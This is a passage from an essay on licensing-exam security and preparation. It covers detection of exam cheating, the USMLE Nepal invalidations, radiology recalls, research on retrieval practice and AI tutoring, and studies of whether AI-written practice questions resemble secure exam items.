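In the 2019 study of real data, the number of test takers the model flagged depended on what share of false accusations the researchers would accept. When they held the estimated share to 1 per cent, the model flagged 26 people. At 10 per cent it flagged 65, of whom six or seven would be innocent if the model was right.

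Even a small false-alarm rate can produce many false accusations when cheating is rare. If 400 of an exam's 40,000 candidates knew questions in advance, a method that catches 80 per cent of them will flag 320 cheaters. If it also flags one honest candidate in a thousand, about 40 of the people flagged, or one in nine, will be innocent. At one in a hundred, it will wrongly flag nearly 400 people, more than half of everyone flagged.

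Exam bodies therefore look for other evidence too. USMLE monitors social media and takes anonymous reports through an app, which has brought in more than 80 tips a year since 2021, according to MDedge's *US Board Discloses Cheating, Grads Say Problem Is Rampant*.

### The invalidated scores from Nepal

On 31 January 2024, USMLE (2024) announced that it had found "a pattern of anomalous exam performance associated with Nepal" and was invalidating the scores of a group of examinees. They would have to take validation exams, new tests of whether they had the knowledge their scores implied. USMLE said highly irregular patterns can indicate earlier access to secure questions, but it did not explain how it had identified the scores.

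Foreign graduates need certification from ECFMG before they can train in American hospitals. Intealth's *Statement on Invalidation of USMLE Examination Scores* (2024) confirmed that certification requires a pass in both Step 1 and the clinical knowledge exam in Step 2, so candidates who lost either score no longer met the requirement. In the South China Morning Post's *‘Discrimination’: Nepal doctors outraged after US licensing exam invalidates their scores*, one doctor who had spent years working towards a place in an American programme said the email had left her devastated.

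Latika Giri, a medical graduate from Kathmandu, sued NBME on 12 February. MDedge reported that 832 graduates were under suspicion. According to The Hospitalist, Giri argued that the board had broken its own procedures by invalidating scores before examinees could argue their case and appeal. She also asked the court to restore the scores while the case went on. Judge Christopher Cooper refused on 23 February, largely because of the risk to patients, which he called "a danger the public should not be forced to shoulder."

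Giri and another doctor, Swechha Shrestha, then pursued the case as a proposed class action, claiming the board had discriminated against them because of their ethnicity and national origin. Cooper dismissed it on 27 January 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Nepali Test-Takers Fail in Bias Suit Against Medical Examiners* (2025) reports that he held the two doctors had waived their claims by signing release forms before they amended their complaint, and that they had not stated a valid discrimination claim in any case. The ruling on those grounds did not settle whether either of them, or anyone else in the group, had seen a question in advance.

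Many Nepali doctors who had not lost a score also objected. The America Nepal Medical Foundation (ANMF, 2024) agreed that USMLE should protect the exam and hold wrongdoers accountable, but complained in its letter of 6 February that USMLE had involved an entire nation. More than 2,700 people signed a petition asking USMLE to make clear that it did not mean to malign every doctor from Nepal.

I think USMLE's public statement was clumsy at best. Residency directors couldn't tell from it which Nepali applicants were under suspicion, so it cast doubt on people whose scores were valid. The investigation is harder to judge from outside. Leaks travel through friends, schools and language groups, so a real leak might well produce a cluster of cases in one country. But an exam body that looks harder at one country will also find more cases there, and coming from that country is very weak evidence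 that a candidate saw the questions.

The case also shows how easily people see cheating in a cluster of high scores. Ahmad Ozair, a medical graduate from India, told MDedge that he became suspicious when several students from a few Nepali schools posted very high scores. He thought it extremely unlikely that three or more candidates from one small area would reach the top 1 per cent worldwide in the same year. He may have been right about the cheating, but the scores he described could not establish it, because such clusters can arise without it. If a school has 50 candidates who are no better or worse than average, the chance that three or more of them reach the top 1 per cent is about 1.4 per cent, so it would happen at about 14 of 1,000 such schools. Students who plan to emigrate may also be stronger than their classmates.

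Validation exams are a reasonable answer to this problem, because they test what a candidate knows without anyone having to prove how she got her earlier score. But honest people can still fail them. On our 200-question exam, someone who knows 70 per cent of the material would have a 95 per cent chance of passing a second time, while someone who knows exactly 65 per cent would have about an even chance. A doctor who took Step 1 years ago has also probably forgotten some of the basic science. Failing a validation exam is therefore better evidence of what a candidate knows now than of whether she cheated.

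### Radiology's "recalls"

American radiologists shared recalled questions much more openly. Residents taking the American Board of Radiology's written exam had to agree not to share its questions, but in January 2012 CNN reported that sharing was widespread. According to Yee, in *Controversy erupts over CNN article on board 'recalls'*, CNN obtained at least 15 years' worth of questions and answers, and the board's executive director, Gary Becker, said about half the questions were the same from year to year.

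The radiologist John Yoo told CNN that groups of residents decided beforehand who would memorise which section of the exam, then met straight afterwards to write everything down for the next class (IRE, an association of investigative journalists, reprinted his account). Matthew Webb, an Army doctor who had trained in San Antonio, made the complaint that prompted the story. Officials at his programme acknowledged that faculty and programme directors knew about these written records, called "recalls", according to Radiology Business' *Army Medical Students Cheated on Rad Board Exam, CNN Reports*.

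If our 200-question exam reused half its questions, a candidate who had memorised all of them could expect to pass while knowing only 30 per cent of the material. Dermatologists also shared recalls, but their board reused only about 20 per cent of its questions, according to AuntMinnie's *CNN*. At that rate, a candidate who had memorised every reused question would need to know about 56 per cent of the material to pass our exam.

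Becker called the practice cheating, but many radiologists thought that was unfair. Leonard Berlin, a senior radiologist near Chicago, said that residents in every specialty had educated themselves with old questions for decades. Posters on a radiology forum claimed that board members had encouraged recalls, and that the recalls served as a study guide because the board had never published one. Diagnostic Imaging's *CNN Investigation Targets Radiology Board Exam Cheating* quotes another radiologist, Joseph Dieber, as saying that some questions were so obscure and so irrelevant to modern practice that nobody would study the topic without knowing the board liked to ask about it.

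These are good arguments against punishing individual radiologists years later. A board that knows about a practice, keeps reusing half its questions and gives candidates little guidance shares the blame. But the arguments don't make the scores valid. If most candidates have the recalls, the exam partly measures how well they memorised a file, and the few who keep their promise are at a disadvantage. Jannette Collins, a department chair in Cincinnati, argued that breaking the policy was unethical because residents had agreed to it in writing.

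The board's main response was to change the exam. Becker said the board had been working since December 2007 on new computer-based tests that would ask candidates to interpret images instead of recalling facts. Health Imaging's *ABR cracks down on exam recalls* reports that the new format was due to start in 2013. A new format makes old recalls less useful, but candidates can memorise cases too, so the board would still need fresh questions.

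### The respiratory care board

The National Board for Respiratory Care (NBRC) runs credentialing exams for respiratory therapists. In 2023 it learned that people were paying to join a Facebook group where members shared confidential material about its exams. In June 2024 NBRC wrote in *An Important Update on Exam Security* that it believed many of the members were trying to gain an unfair advantage and that the person running the group was knowingly helping them.

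The board had already sued a former therapist in Oklahoma, alleging that she had misused its copyrighted material and trade secrets in her online tutoring business, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical Board Alleges Therapist Used Trade Secrets for Tutoring* (2023). The complaint mentions preparation questions, answers and explanations. NBRC sells self-assessment exams for practice as well as running the real ones. The distinction matters for judging the harm because copying a self-assessment exam gives nobody advance knowledge unless the same questions appear on the real exam. NBRC says the Facebook group shared both kinds of material.

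NBRC responded by opening a web page where anyone can report suspected fraud and devoting a lecture at a professional conference to the limits of legitimate preparation. It also reminded candidates that asking someone what is on the exam breaks its rules. That rule is stricter than many candidates would expect, and would cover even a message to a colleague such as "Was there much on ventilators?"

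### How good recalls are

People selling USMLE recalls under pseudonyms on social media charge $300 to $2,000, according to Medscape research reported by MDedge. Some advertise on Facebook with fake profiles and ask buyers to message them privately. Others are friends who have taken the exam and written down what they remember.

A small collection of that kind helps a candidate little, even if every question in it is genuine. Suppose the secure pool holds 2,000 questions and each version of our exam uses 200 of them at random. If a friend remembers 40 live questions, only about four will appear on the candidate's version. With perfect recall, those four raise her chance of passing from 8 or 9 per cent to about 12 or 13 per cent. To meet 40 familiar questions, she would need a file of about 400, which is more than one person sees in a single sitting. That is why organised groups, repeat test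 takers and collections built up over years do much more damage than one friend.

Recalls also vary in quality. Dermatology residents told CNN that their value depended on how accurately someone had memorised the questions. Leaving out the patient's age or one laboratory result may change which answer is correct. The answers are often guesses, since the person who wrote down the question may have got it wrong in the exam. Some radiologists defended recalls as a grey area partly because the answers appeared in a different order from the real exam. But the change in order will mislead only readers who memorised the right answer's letter rather than what it says.

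Old files also contain questions that the exam body has since retired, and the correct answers to medical questions can change when treatment guidelines do. A buyer cannot compare a file with the secure question pool before paying, and complaining to USMLE about fake questions would mean admitting that she tried to buy real ones.

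## What practice questions and AI tutoring do for competence

Memorising a recall file raises a candidate's score by teaching her particular answers. Ordinary practice can do the same if she repeats a question bank until she recognises every question. But practice can also teach her the material and get her used to the exam's format.

Of the material, the skill of eliminating wrong options, and memorised answers, only the material is much use at work. A doctor who understands why lisinopril can make the tongue swell can apply that knowledge to a patient whose case is unlike any she has read about. Skill at eliminating wrong options won't help her much on a ward, because she won't have a list of answers to choose from. A memorised answer helps only on an exam that repeats the question.

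Learning the format does make a score more accurate, though. The earlier candidate who knows 70 per cent of the material would almost certainly pass. But if she misjudges the time and leaves the last 15 of the 200 questions blank, she can expect 129.5 marks, just short of the pass mark, and has only an even chance of passing. A timed mock exam or two could correct her pacing without teaching her any medicine, and her score would then reflect what she knows.

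### Why answering questions helps memory

Psychologists call the effort of recalling something "retrieval practice". Edwina Abbott ran the first experiments on it in 1909, according to *The Use of Retrieval Practice in the Health Professions*, but interest was intermittent until two experiments were published in 2006.

In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) gave 120 students two short passages from a TOEFL preparation book, one about the sun and one about sea otters. Each student read one passage twice. They read the other once, then wrote down as much as they could remember, without being told what they had missed. Five minutes later, students recalled more of the passage they had reread (81 per cent, against 75 per cent of the other). Those who came back after a week recalled more of the passage they had tested themselves on (56 per cent, against 42 per cent of the reread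 one).

In the second experiment, one group read a passage about 14 times over four sessions. Another read it about three and a half times in one session, then tried to recall it three times. A week later the first group remembered 40 per cent and the second 61 per cent, although the first group had been more confident that they would remember it. Rereading probably feels productive because people remember the material well for a few minutes afterwards.

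These students only had to reproduce a short text, which is very different from applying a rule of evidence to new facts. *Does pre-testing promote better retention than post-testing?* cites a later meta-analysis of 61 studies in which testing beat restudying by half a standard deviation, which would move an average student up to about the 69th percentile. Another meta-analysis found a somewhat smaller advantage, 0.40 standard deviations, when students had to use what they learned in ways that differed from the original practice, but transfer doesn't happen with every kind of content.

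Students in general make little use of self-testing as a way to learn. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* reports that learners, including those in the health sciences, often prefer rereading. Many who do test themselves see it only as a way to check what they know. Licensing candidates are an exception because they work through thousands of practice questions, whether or not they do it to learn.

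### Learning the material or the answers

*The Effect of Spaced Repetition on Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (2024) gives some idea of how much people learn from a question beyond its answer. Researchers randomly assigned 26,258 American family physicians and residents to groups as they used their specialty board's self-assessment. Some saw six of their earlier questions again, once or twice, while a control group saw no repeats. The researchers gave priority to questions the doctors had got wrong while feeling sure they were right.

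The doctors who had seen repeats then scored 58 per cent on the test of learning, against 43 per cent for the control group. A year later everyone answered rewritten versions of their questions, and the repeat group scored 58 per cent against the control group's 52 per cent. The advantage had shrunk from about fifteen percentage points to six. Taken at face value, about 40 per cent of the gain remained after the change of wording, though some of the drop may be ordinary forgetting over the year. Two repeats worked better than one, even on the rewritten questions.

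When a candidate's score rises on her second pass through a question bank, only part of the gain is real improvement. She needs questions she has never seen to find out how much.

*Spaced Education to Optimize Prostate Cancer Screening* (Kerfoot and Conlin, 2024) reports a trial from 2007 to 2009 that measured whether practice questions change what clinicians do at work. Clinicians often order the PSA blood test to screen for prostate cancer. The major guidelines disagreed on many points, but none recommended routine screening for healthy men under 40 or over 75. Many clinicians still screened these men.

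Ninety-five clinicians at eight veterans' hospitals took part. Over 36 weeks, one of the trial's two groups received 36 short emails, each with a patient's story, a question about whether to order the test, and then the answer with an explanation. Each of nine teaching points appeared four times, with different patient details. The whole course took a typical clinician about 90 minutes.

In the 72 weeks after the emails stopped, clinicians who had received them ordered 7.8 per cent of their screening tests for men of the wrong age, compared with 13.1 per cent in the control group. This is unusually direct evidence that practice questions can affect patient care. But the trial covered one yes-or-no decision, and no licensing candidate will answer 36 questions about a single decision. The clinicians had also scored 72 per cent on a test of the guidelines beforehand, so many of them already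 knew the rule they were breaking. Kerfoot and Conlin suggest that the emails helped clinicians act on what they knew, and may eventually have worked more as reminders than as lessons.

Similar schemes don't always work. *Spaced education in medical residents* describes a randomised trial that emailed trainee doctors key points ("clinical pearls"). It found no overall reduction in errors on questions about those points, although first-year trainees made about 17 per cent fewer. This might be because trainees may have simply read the pearls, with little reason to recall anything. The estimate was also too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

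### Question banks and exam scores

The studies of real licensing exams are weaker than these trials, because they compare candidates who chose to do many questions with candidates who chose to do fewer.

Deng, Gluckstein and Larsen (2015), in *Student-directed retrieval practice is a predictor of medical licensing examination performance*, surveyed 72 students at one American medical school. All of them had used practice questions, 3,870 on average. After the researchers controlled for grades, admission-test scores, test anxiety and other factors, every 445 additional questions were associated with one more point on Step 1, which was then reported as a three-digit score. The plausible range was about 290 to 950 questions per point. If a question and its explanation take three minutes, 445 of them take about 22 hours, which is a lot of work for one point when students' scores typically differed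 from the average by about eleven.

Clemmons, Vuk and Jarrett (2023), in *Educational Videos Versus Question Banks*, used a company's records of student activity rather than students' memories. In two classes of 164 and 163 students at an Arkansas medical school, each additional point on Step 1 was associated with very roughly 170 to 250 additional questions. Second-year grades predicted the score three or four times as strongly as question counts did. The records covered only one commercial product, so a student with a low count might have done thousands of questions elsewhere.

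Diligent students may do more practice questions and also score well for other reasons, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge. Their results and those from Arkansas offer some evidence against the simplest version of this problem, because the number of questions students did was almost unrelated to their grades in class. If hard-working students were just doing more of everything, those who did more questions should also have had better grades. Deng and colleagues also note that the number of cards students saw in Firecracker, a commercial flashcard program, was unrelated to their scores. But neither finding rules out the possibility that some students coasted through their courses and then worked very hard for Step 1.

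Such correlations can easily mislead. In the Arkansas data, students who watched more teaching videos scored lower on Step 1, and Clemmons and colleagues advise students to limit their watching. I doubt that videos made anyone worse at medicine. In the first class, heavy watchers already had lower first-year grades, and Clemmons and colleagues suggest that struggling students may turn to videos because they don't feel ready for questions. Similar differences between students could also affect the result for questions, so I would treat it with some caution too.

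Weak evidence suggests that question banks teach material as well as format. *Resources That Improve Medical Board Licensing Examination Performance* studied osteopathic medical students, who take the COMLEX exam and may also take the USMLE. The number of questions they did in banks marketed for the USMLE correlated at least as strongly with their COMLEX scores (0.42) as with their USMLE Step 1 scores (0.38), which would be odd if the banks mainly taught the USMLE's style of question. However, students who took both exams did much better on COMLEX than those who took only COMLEX, and they had the most reason to buy USMLE products, so the correlation may partly reflect stronger students using those banks more.

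Not every study finds a benefit. Among 36 foreign medical graduates in *The Correlation Between International Medical Graduates' Self-Study Habits*, those who did more practice questions had slightly lower Step 2 scores. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The percentage of practice questions a student gets right says far more about her likely exam score than the number she does. *Correlation of Medical College Admission Test Scores and Self-assessment Materials* reports that percentages correct in the UWorld bank accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation in 383 students' Step 1 scores. A candidate can therefore use her percentage to judge whether she is ready, but the correlation doesn't show that UWorld taught the students anything, since someone who already knows medicine will do well on both the questions and the exam.

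The evidence for the bar exam is thinner. The *Post-Graduate Bar Exam Success Interventions Literature Review* from AccessLex, a non-profit that studies legal education, describes two studies in which graduates who wrote more practice essays were more likely to pass. *A Preliminary Study Looking Beyond LSAT and LGPA* (Jiang, Curcio and D'Haene, 2019) cites an older survey in which people who passed had taken almost twice as many practice tests as people who failed. In the paper's own survey of 72 first-time candidates in Georgia, those who failed were less likely to have written timed essays, but only four people failed, so this is very weak evidence.

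For AccessLex's *Approaching the Bar* (2021), recent law graduates in California recorded their activities in half-hour blocks for seven weeks. They studied for a median of 8.1 hours a day, according to ABA Journal's *When it comes to studying for the bar exam*. People who studied that much had a better than 75 per cent chance of passing, but 77 per cent of the whole group passed. Those who studied ten hours or more were more likely to say that they ran out of time in the exam. Perhaps they were exhausted, or had studied so long because they were already struggling.

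Some candidates also have more time to practise than others, so the number of practice essays they complete may partly reflect how much free time they had. AccessLex's study for the New York bar examiners drew on 7,000 survey responses. It found that people who worked longer hours or lived in larger households while preparing were less likely to pass at the first attempt, according to ABA Journal's *These factors help predict whether a law grad will pass the bar*.

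This problem affects the pass rates that commercial courses advertise. Kaplan advertises a 92 per cent pass rate for its bar course, based on a survey of first-time candidates who had completed 75 per cent of the assigned practice. Suppose 1,000 people buy a course and 700 of them pass. If 500 finish most of the work and 460 of those pass, the company can advertise 92 per cent, even though fewer than half of its other customers passed. These results could occur even if the course helped nobody. BARBRI, a rival company, makes much the same complaint in *Do US Bar Exam Pass Rates Really Matter?*, but adds that its own rate would also exceed 90 per cent under such conditions.

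### Whether drilling crowds out other learning

Answering 4,000 practice questions at three minutes each takes 200 hours, or five full working weeks, which a medical student could spend with patients. Practice questions also simplify the job, because someone else has picked out the relevant facts and the right answer is already on the page. At work, a doctor has to decide what to ask, and a lawyer has to notice that a case involves hearsay without the client mentioning it. So a student could become very good at recognising an illness from a written description but remain poor at noticing it in a patient.

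There is little direct evidence that this happens. *Exploring the usage of learning resources by medical students* reports a survey of 44 students. Those who relied daily on three or more textbooks averaged 72.6 on their exam and the rest averaged 51.1, but only six students were in the textbook group. Using more question banks made no clear difference.

Question counts were only weakly linked to class grades, and the students who did the most questions did not have worse grades, as they should have if drilling had displaced coursework. This is some reassurance about lectures and textbooks, but not about what students learn on the wards, because they normally take Step 1 before most of their clinical training. I would worry more about Step 2 and the British final-year exam, because students prepare for them while they are supposed to be seeing patients. Bar candidates mostly drill after law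 school, so drilling takes time from paid work rather than classes.

The objection applies most strongly to the last thousand questions a candidate practises. The clinicians in the PSA trial answered 72 per cent correctly in the first round, 85 per cent in the second, 88 per cent in the third and 90 per cent in the fourth. A candidate who keeps drilling a topic she knows will probably also gain less from each round. Now that Step 1 is pass/fail, a student who is comfortably above the pass mark gains nothing on the exam from another few points and would do better to spend more of her time on something else.

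### Trials of AI tutoring

An AI assistant can get a candidate to recall more, or it can spare her the effort. Scores achieved while using the assistant don't show which happened. In *Comparing AI-Assisted Problem-Solving Ability With Internet Search Engine and e-Books*, medical students who used ChatGPT-4o to answer questions on a pharmacology topic they hadn't studied outscored students who had studied it but had only their own knowledge, e-books or Google. The researchers rightly didn't describe the higher scores as learning.

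Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested how students performed after AI help was removed. Nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers, or only their usual materials. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, and the hint-giving version raised them by 127 per cent. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. The hint-giving version largely avoided this loss but produced no clear gain.

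Licensing candidates also have to sit the exam alone, so they should take the result seriously. It applies most directly to those who paste a question into a chatbot before trying it. Candidates who answer first and then ask for an explanation have already practiced recall, and are using the chatbot much like the printed explanations in a question bank. Candidates are also adults who prepare for months with a career at stake, so they may be less tempted than a sixteen-year-old to copy an answer and move on, though I wouldn't count on it at the end of a ten-hour day.

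Kestin and colleagues (2025) reported a much more positive result in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*. In their trial, 194 Harvard physics students learned one topic in a well-run class and another at home with an AI tutor. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time. The instructors had built the tutor for this purpose, giving it worked solutions and instructing it to take one step at a time.

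This is good evidence that a carefully designed tutor can teach new material quickly. It is weaker evidence of what a candidate would learn from a general-purpose chatbot without worked solutions. The students also took their tests soon after the lessons, and Roediger and Karpicke's rereaders were ahead after five minutes too. The tests don't show whether the physics students still had their advantage months later, which matters more for someone who will sit the bar in July and advise clients in November.

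The trial with participants most like licensing candidates is *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*. Forty-four second-year students prepared one pathology case with a custom version of ChatGPT built around their curriculum, and another in their usual way without guidance. When students had used the AI, teachers marked their written preparation 0.71 standard deviations higher and their group discussion 0.78 higher, which are large effects. But the researchers found no statistically significant benefit on a later test of what the students remembered.

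A trial of 44 people could easily miss a modest benefit, such as the quarter of a standard deviation by which repeating questions improved the family doctors' scores on rewritten versions. But 16 of the 26 students who left comments thought that preparing with the AI took longer, so some of the better discussion may have come from more preparation.

None of these trials measured licensing exam scores. I think AI tutoring probably helps candidates who make themselves try a question before turning to the AI, but I wouldn't assume it helps those who don't.

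### How accurate the answers and explanations are

Early chatbots were poor tutors for licensing exams. In *Evaluation of GPT-based large language generative AI models as study aids*, Nagamori, Kosai and colleagues (2025) gave models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era questions from Japan's 2023 licensing exam for dietitians. The pass mark was 60 per cent. ChatGPT got 42.8 per cent right, and the best version of Microsoft's Bing got 66.2 per cent. All the models sometimes changed their answers when the researchers repeated a question.

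Even when the researchers gave ChatGPT the correct answers and short explanations before asking the questions, it got only 53.5 per cent right. A student who asked that model to explain an official answer could easily have received an equally fluent argument for a different one.

Newer models are much better. For *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026), Ul Haq and Cabot gave 60 models 30 sample exams from an international certification for software testers, with 1,171 questions in all. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reached the 65 per cent pass mark on every exam. Among smaller models, GPT-5 mini passed 29 exams, GPT-5 nano 25 and the older GPT-4.1 nano 18. So it matters which model a candidate uses, and people on free plans should check which one they have.

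Stronger models have come out since, so a candidate using a leading assistant should now see fewer mistakes of this kind. But these figures can't be used as error rates for the bar exam or the USMLE. The sample exams were public, so some of the questions may have been in the models' training data. A model can also pass with a score of 65 per cent while losing more than a third of the marks.

Ul Haq and Cabot told the models to give only the chosen option, without an explanation, so their results can't show whether the reasoning behind a right answer was sound.

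A right answer with a wrong explanation can teach a candidate something dangerous. Suppose an assistant correctly picks lisinopril in the invented question about the woman with the swollen tongue, but explains that she is having an ordinary allergic reaction that antihistamines will treat. The candidate will get the question right on the exam, but will have learned the wrong treatment for swelling that can block a patient's airway. Histamine doesn't cause this kind of swelling, so antihistamines do little for it. The candidate's practice scores and exam result may never reveal the mistake.

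Explanations can also be out of date. Until December 2024, lawyers in US federal courts could present evidence of a witness's earlier contradictory statement before giving the witness a chance to explain it. The amended Rule 613(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence normally requires them to give the witness that chance first. Decades of textbooks, cases and practice questions describe the old rule, and AI models have learned from them. Medicine has the same problem. In 2012 the US Preventive Services Task Force advised against PSA screening for men of any age, but in 2018 it began advising men aged 55 to 69 to decide individually with their doctors.

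Candidates also need to know which version of the material their exam tests, since an exam body may be slow to adopt changes. The software testers' board publishes sample exams for both old and current syllabuses, and a candidate could easily practise on the wrong one.

A candidate can still use AI explanations. She can ask which rule or guideline an explanation relies on, then read the official text. She can also ask the question again in a new conversation and treat a changed answer as a warning, but getting the same answer proves little because a model can repeat an error. If the assistant disagrees with a question bank's answer, she should look the point up, because either could be wrong.

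### How to help with a wrong answer

Suppose a candidate chose amlodipine in the question about the swollen tongue and asks an assistant why she was wrong. A quick reply would be that the answer is lisinopril, because drugs in its class can cause this kind of swelling. That explanation is true, and it is enough for her to answer the same question correctly next time.

A good tutor would first ask why she chose amlodipine. She says she remembered that it causes swelling, and she is right. The drug relaxes small arteries, so fluid leaks into the surrounding tissue and gravity pulls it down to the ankles. She knew the fact but treated two different kinds of swelling as one, and another list of side effects wouldn't have fixed that.

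The assistant can now explain the difference. Lisinopril blocks an enzyme that normally breaks down bradykinin, a chemical that makes blood vessels leaky. When bradykinin builds up, the lips and tongue can swell. The absence of a rash or itching suggests bradykinin rather than an allergy, because an allergic reaction often causes both.

Of the other two options, hydrochlorothiazide is a diuretic that more typically causes low potassium, low sodium and gout, while metoprolol slows the heart and can make people tired. Almost any drug can cause an allergic reaction in somebody, which is why the question asks for the most likely cause.

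Then the assistant should change the facts one at a time and have her answer before it comments:

- The woman's ankles swell by the evening, and her face is normal. Now amlodipine is the likely cause.
- She has taken lisinopril for two years, not three weeks. It is still the likely cause, because the reaction can begin long after the first tablet. This version catches anyone who had simply learned to blame the newest drug.
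- She comes out in itchy hives and starts wheezing minutes after her first dose of an antibiotic. This is a severe allergic reaction, and she needs adrenaline at once.

The assistant could also drop the answer choices and ask the candidate what she would check first if this patient walked into her clinic. The candidate should say the airway. The patient would need that checked first, but the original question didn't cover it.

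Finally, she needs to see the idea again after she has had time to forget it. In the PSA trial, a point from week 1 came back in weeks 4, 10 and 19, each time with a different patient. Someone with six weeks left could return to it after three days, two weeks and five weeks. Unless her assistant can schedule reminders, she will have to put the dates in a calendar or make a flashcard.

The later questions should be mixed with other topics so that she doesn't know what is being tested. One might describe a man who has had a dry cough since he started ramipril, a drug of the same class, and ask for the cause. She may get the question about the woman with the swollen tongue right just by remembering it, but if she also gets this one right, she has learned something about the drugs.

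## AI-written questions that resemble secret ones

A candidate who asks an AI assistant for twenty questions on high blood pressure may get one that closely resembles a live exam question. The model may have written it from general medical knowledge and the public blueprint, in which case the two are similar because they cover the same material. Or it may have reproduced a live question from its training data or from a file the candidate uploaded. The wording could be identical in both cases, but only the second reveals information from the secure pool.

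### Memorised and uploaded questions

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from the web. Candidates post exam questions they remember on forums and file-sharing sites, so some questions still in use have probably ended up in training data. A model is most likely to repeat a passage word for word if the passage appeared many times in that data, so it is more likely to reproduce a question copied across dozens of sites than one posted once.

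Some of the exam material on the web was released officially, so a chatbot that recites it reveals nothing secret. For example, *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) describes a set of 667 retired USMLE questions that NBME released for a research competition in 2024.

It is very hard to say how often a chatbot reproduces a live question, because an outside researcher would need access to the secure pool to check for matches, and an exam body that found one would have good reasons to keep quiet about it. Companies take months to train and release a model, so the exam body may have retired a question by the time a chatbot can reproduce it. But some questions stay in use for a long time, like the tort question that appeared on four bar exams over eleven years.

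Whether a company trains its models on a question that a candidate pastes into a chatbot depends on the company, the type of account and the settings. OpenAI, for example, has trained models on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out. By default it has not trained on text from business accounts or from its API, the service through which other companies' software sends text to a model. Companies change these terms, so candidates should check the current ones. Opting out makes it less likely that a future model will learn the question, but the candidate has still disclosed it to the company, and the exam rules are about disclosure.

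Exam bodies also worry about this with their own questions. Walker and Jiang, who work for the commission that certifies physician assistants in the United States, warn in a paper with Xiong that security rules may make it infeasible to send unreleased questions to a commercial AI service. They ran most of their tests on a university's computers, using open-weight models, which anyone can download. But they also had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rate questions from the physician assistants' exam through the company's API, so the commission evidently accepted disclosing at least some of its questions.

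Uploads are a more immediate problem than memorisation. A candidate might upload a file of recalls and ask for fifty similar questions. Without remembering anything about the exam, the model can change the patients' ages, swap a few drugs and return fifty questions that still teach the points tested by the live ones. These are recalled questions, as PMBR's swindler and waiter questions were, because they were written from live questions. The assistant can't compare the file with the secure pool, but a file name like "Step 1 recalls, June" is fairly strong evidence of the file's origin.

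A study company could do the same thing on a larger scale by pooling the uploads of thousands of customers and having a model rewrite them for its question bank. It could end up with much of what PMBR collected without sending anyone to take the exam.

### The family medicine study

The other route, in which the model sees only public information, is easier to study. In *New Exam Security Questions in the AI Era*, Wang, Prendergast and Lottridge (2025) chose four topics from the blueprint of the American Board of Family Medicine, which certifies family doctors. Two of the researchers work for American medical boards and the third works for a testing company.

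For the public set, they told three models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) to write questions in the style of the board's exam, and gave them only a public description of a clinical task, such as "Managing the patient with high blood pressure". Each model wrote ten questions on each topic, for a total of 120. GPT-4o wrote the 40 questions in the guided set, for which it also received the board's internal writing guidelines, example exam questions and detailed blueprint categories.

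The researchers then measured how alike the two sets were. An encoder is a program that turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, 768 in this case, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two such lists, *a* and *b*:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, so only direction affects the score. Two lists that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. For example, the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96.

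The study used two encoders trained on medical text, BioBERT and PubMedBERT. For each model and topic, the researchers averaged the similarity of all 100 pairings of a public question with a guided one. The overall average was 0.56 on BioBERT and 0.70 on PubMedBERT, but the topics differed a lot. These are the ranges across the three models:

| Topic of the guided questions | BioBERT | PubMedBERT |
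|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 0.64–0.77 | 0.84–0.87 |
| Flu and other viral pneumonia | 0.60–0.70 | 0.79–0.83 |
| Mental health emergencies | 0.44–0.51 | 0.68–0.71 |
| Immunisation | 0.43 | 0.42–0.47 |

Wang and colleagues treat 0.65 as the start of "high similarity" and 0.90 as the start of near-duplication. In the paper's tables, 3 of the 12 comparisons on BioBERT and 9 of the 12 on PubMedBERT reached 0.65, though the text gives other counts in places. None of the averages reached 0.90, but each covers 100 pairs, so a few individual pairs could have. The mental health questions score below 0.65 on one encoder and above it on the other, so the threshold doesn't mark the same degree of similarity on both.

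The paper also prints many of the questions, which are more informative than the scores. In the ten guided questions on flu, for example, the answer is the antiviral drug oseltamivir in five, influenza as the cause or diagnosis in four, and a rapid flu test in one. The printed public questions on fever and cough mostly describe bacterial pneumonia, and six of the ten answers are antibiotics. None is an antiviral, though three of the questions offer one as a wrong answer. A candidate who memorised the public questions and chose answers by resemblance would do badly on the guided ones.

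The topic with the highest scores has the same problem. All ten printed public questions on high blood pressure concern patients who aren't yet taking medication for it, and in six the answer is to try lifestyle changes first. Six of the ten guided questions ask what to do next for a patient who is already on medication, and lifestyle changes alone are never the answer. An encoder represents the two sets similarly because both mention middle-aged men, readings such as 152/94 and drugs such as lisinopril.

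The study's main limitation is that it compares AI-written questions with other AI-written questions. The guided set stands in for the real exam, but it consists of unedited first drafts, and five of its questions have the answer oseltamivir, which no board would allow on one exam. The board could run a more useful test privately by finding the closest AI-written match for each of its live questions.

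It would also need a baseline, such as the human-written questions on high blood pressure in commercial question banks and textbooks. These might also score 0.85 against the guided set. If they do, AI has added little to a resemblance that exam bodies have tolerated for decades.

The low scores are just as hard to interpret. For the immunisation topic, the public prompt asked for questions about a routine check-up for a healthy adult, and the models mostly wrote about screening. A prompt that named immunisation would presumably have produced questions closer to the secret ones. So the study can't separate the effect of the board's confidential material from the effect of asking for a different subject.

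### Whether resemblance is a leak

Wang and colleagues worry that closely matching practice questions could put the confidentiality and validity of exams at risk. The argument is that AI can write questions close to the live ones, and that practising on them raises a candidate's score by more than her knowledge, which would have much the same effect as leaking the exam.

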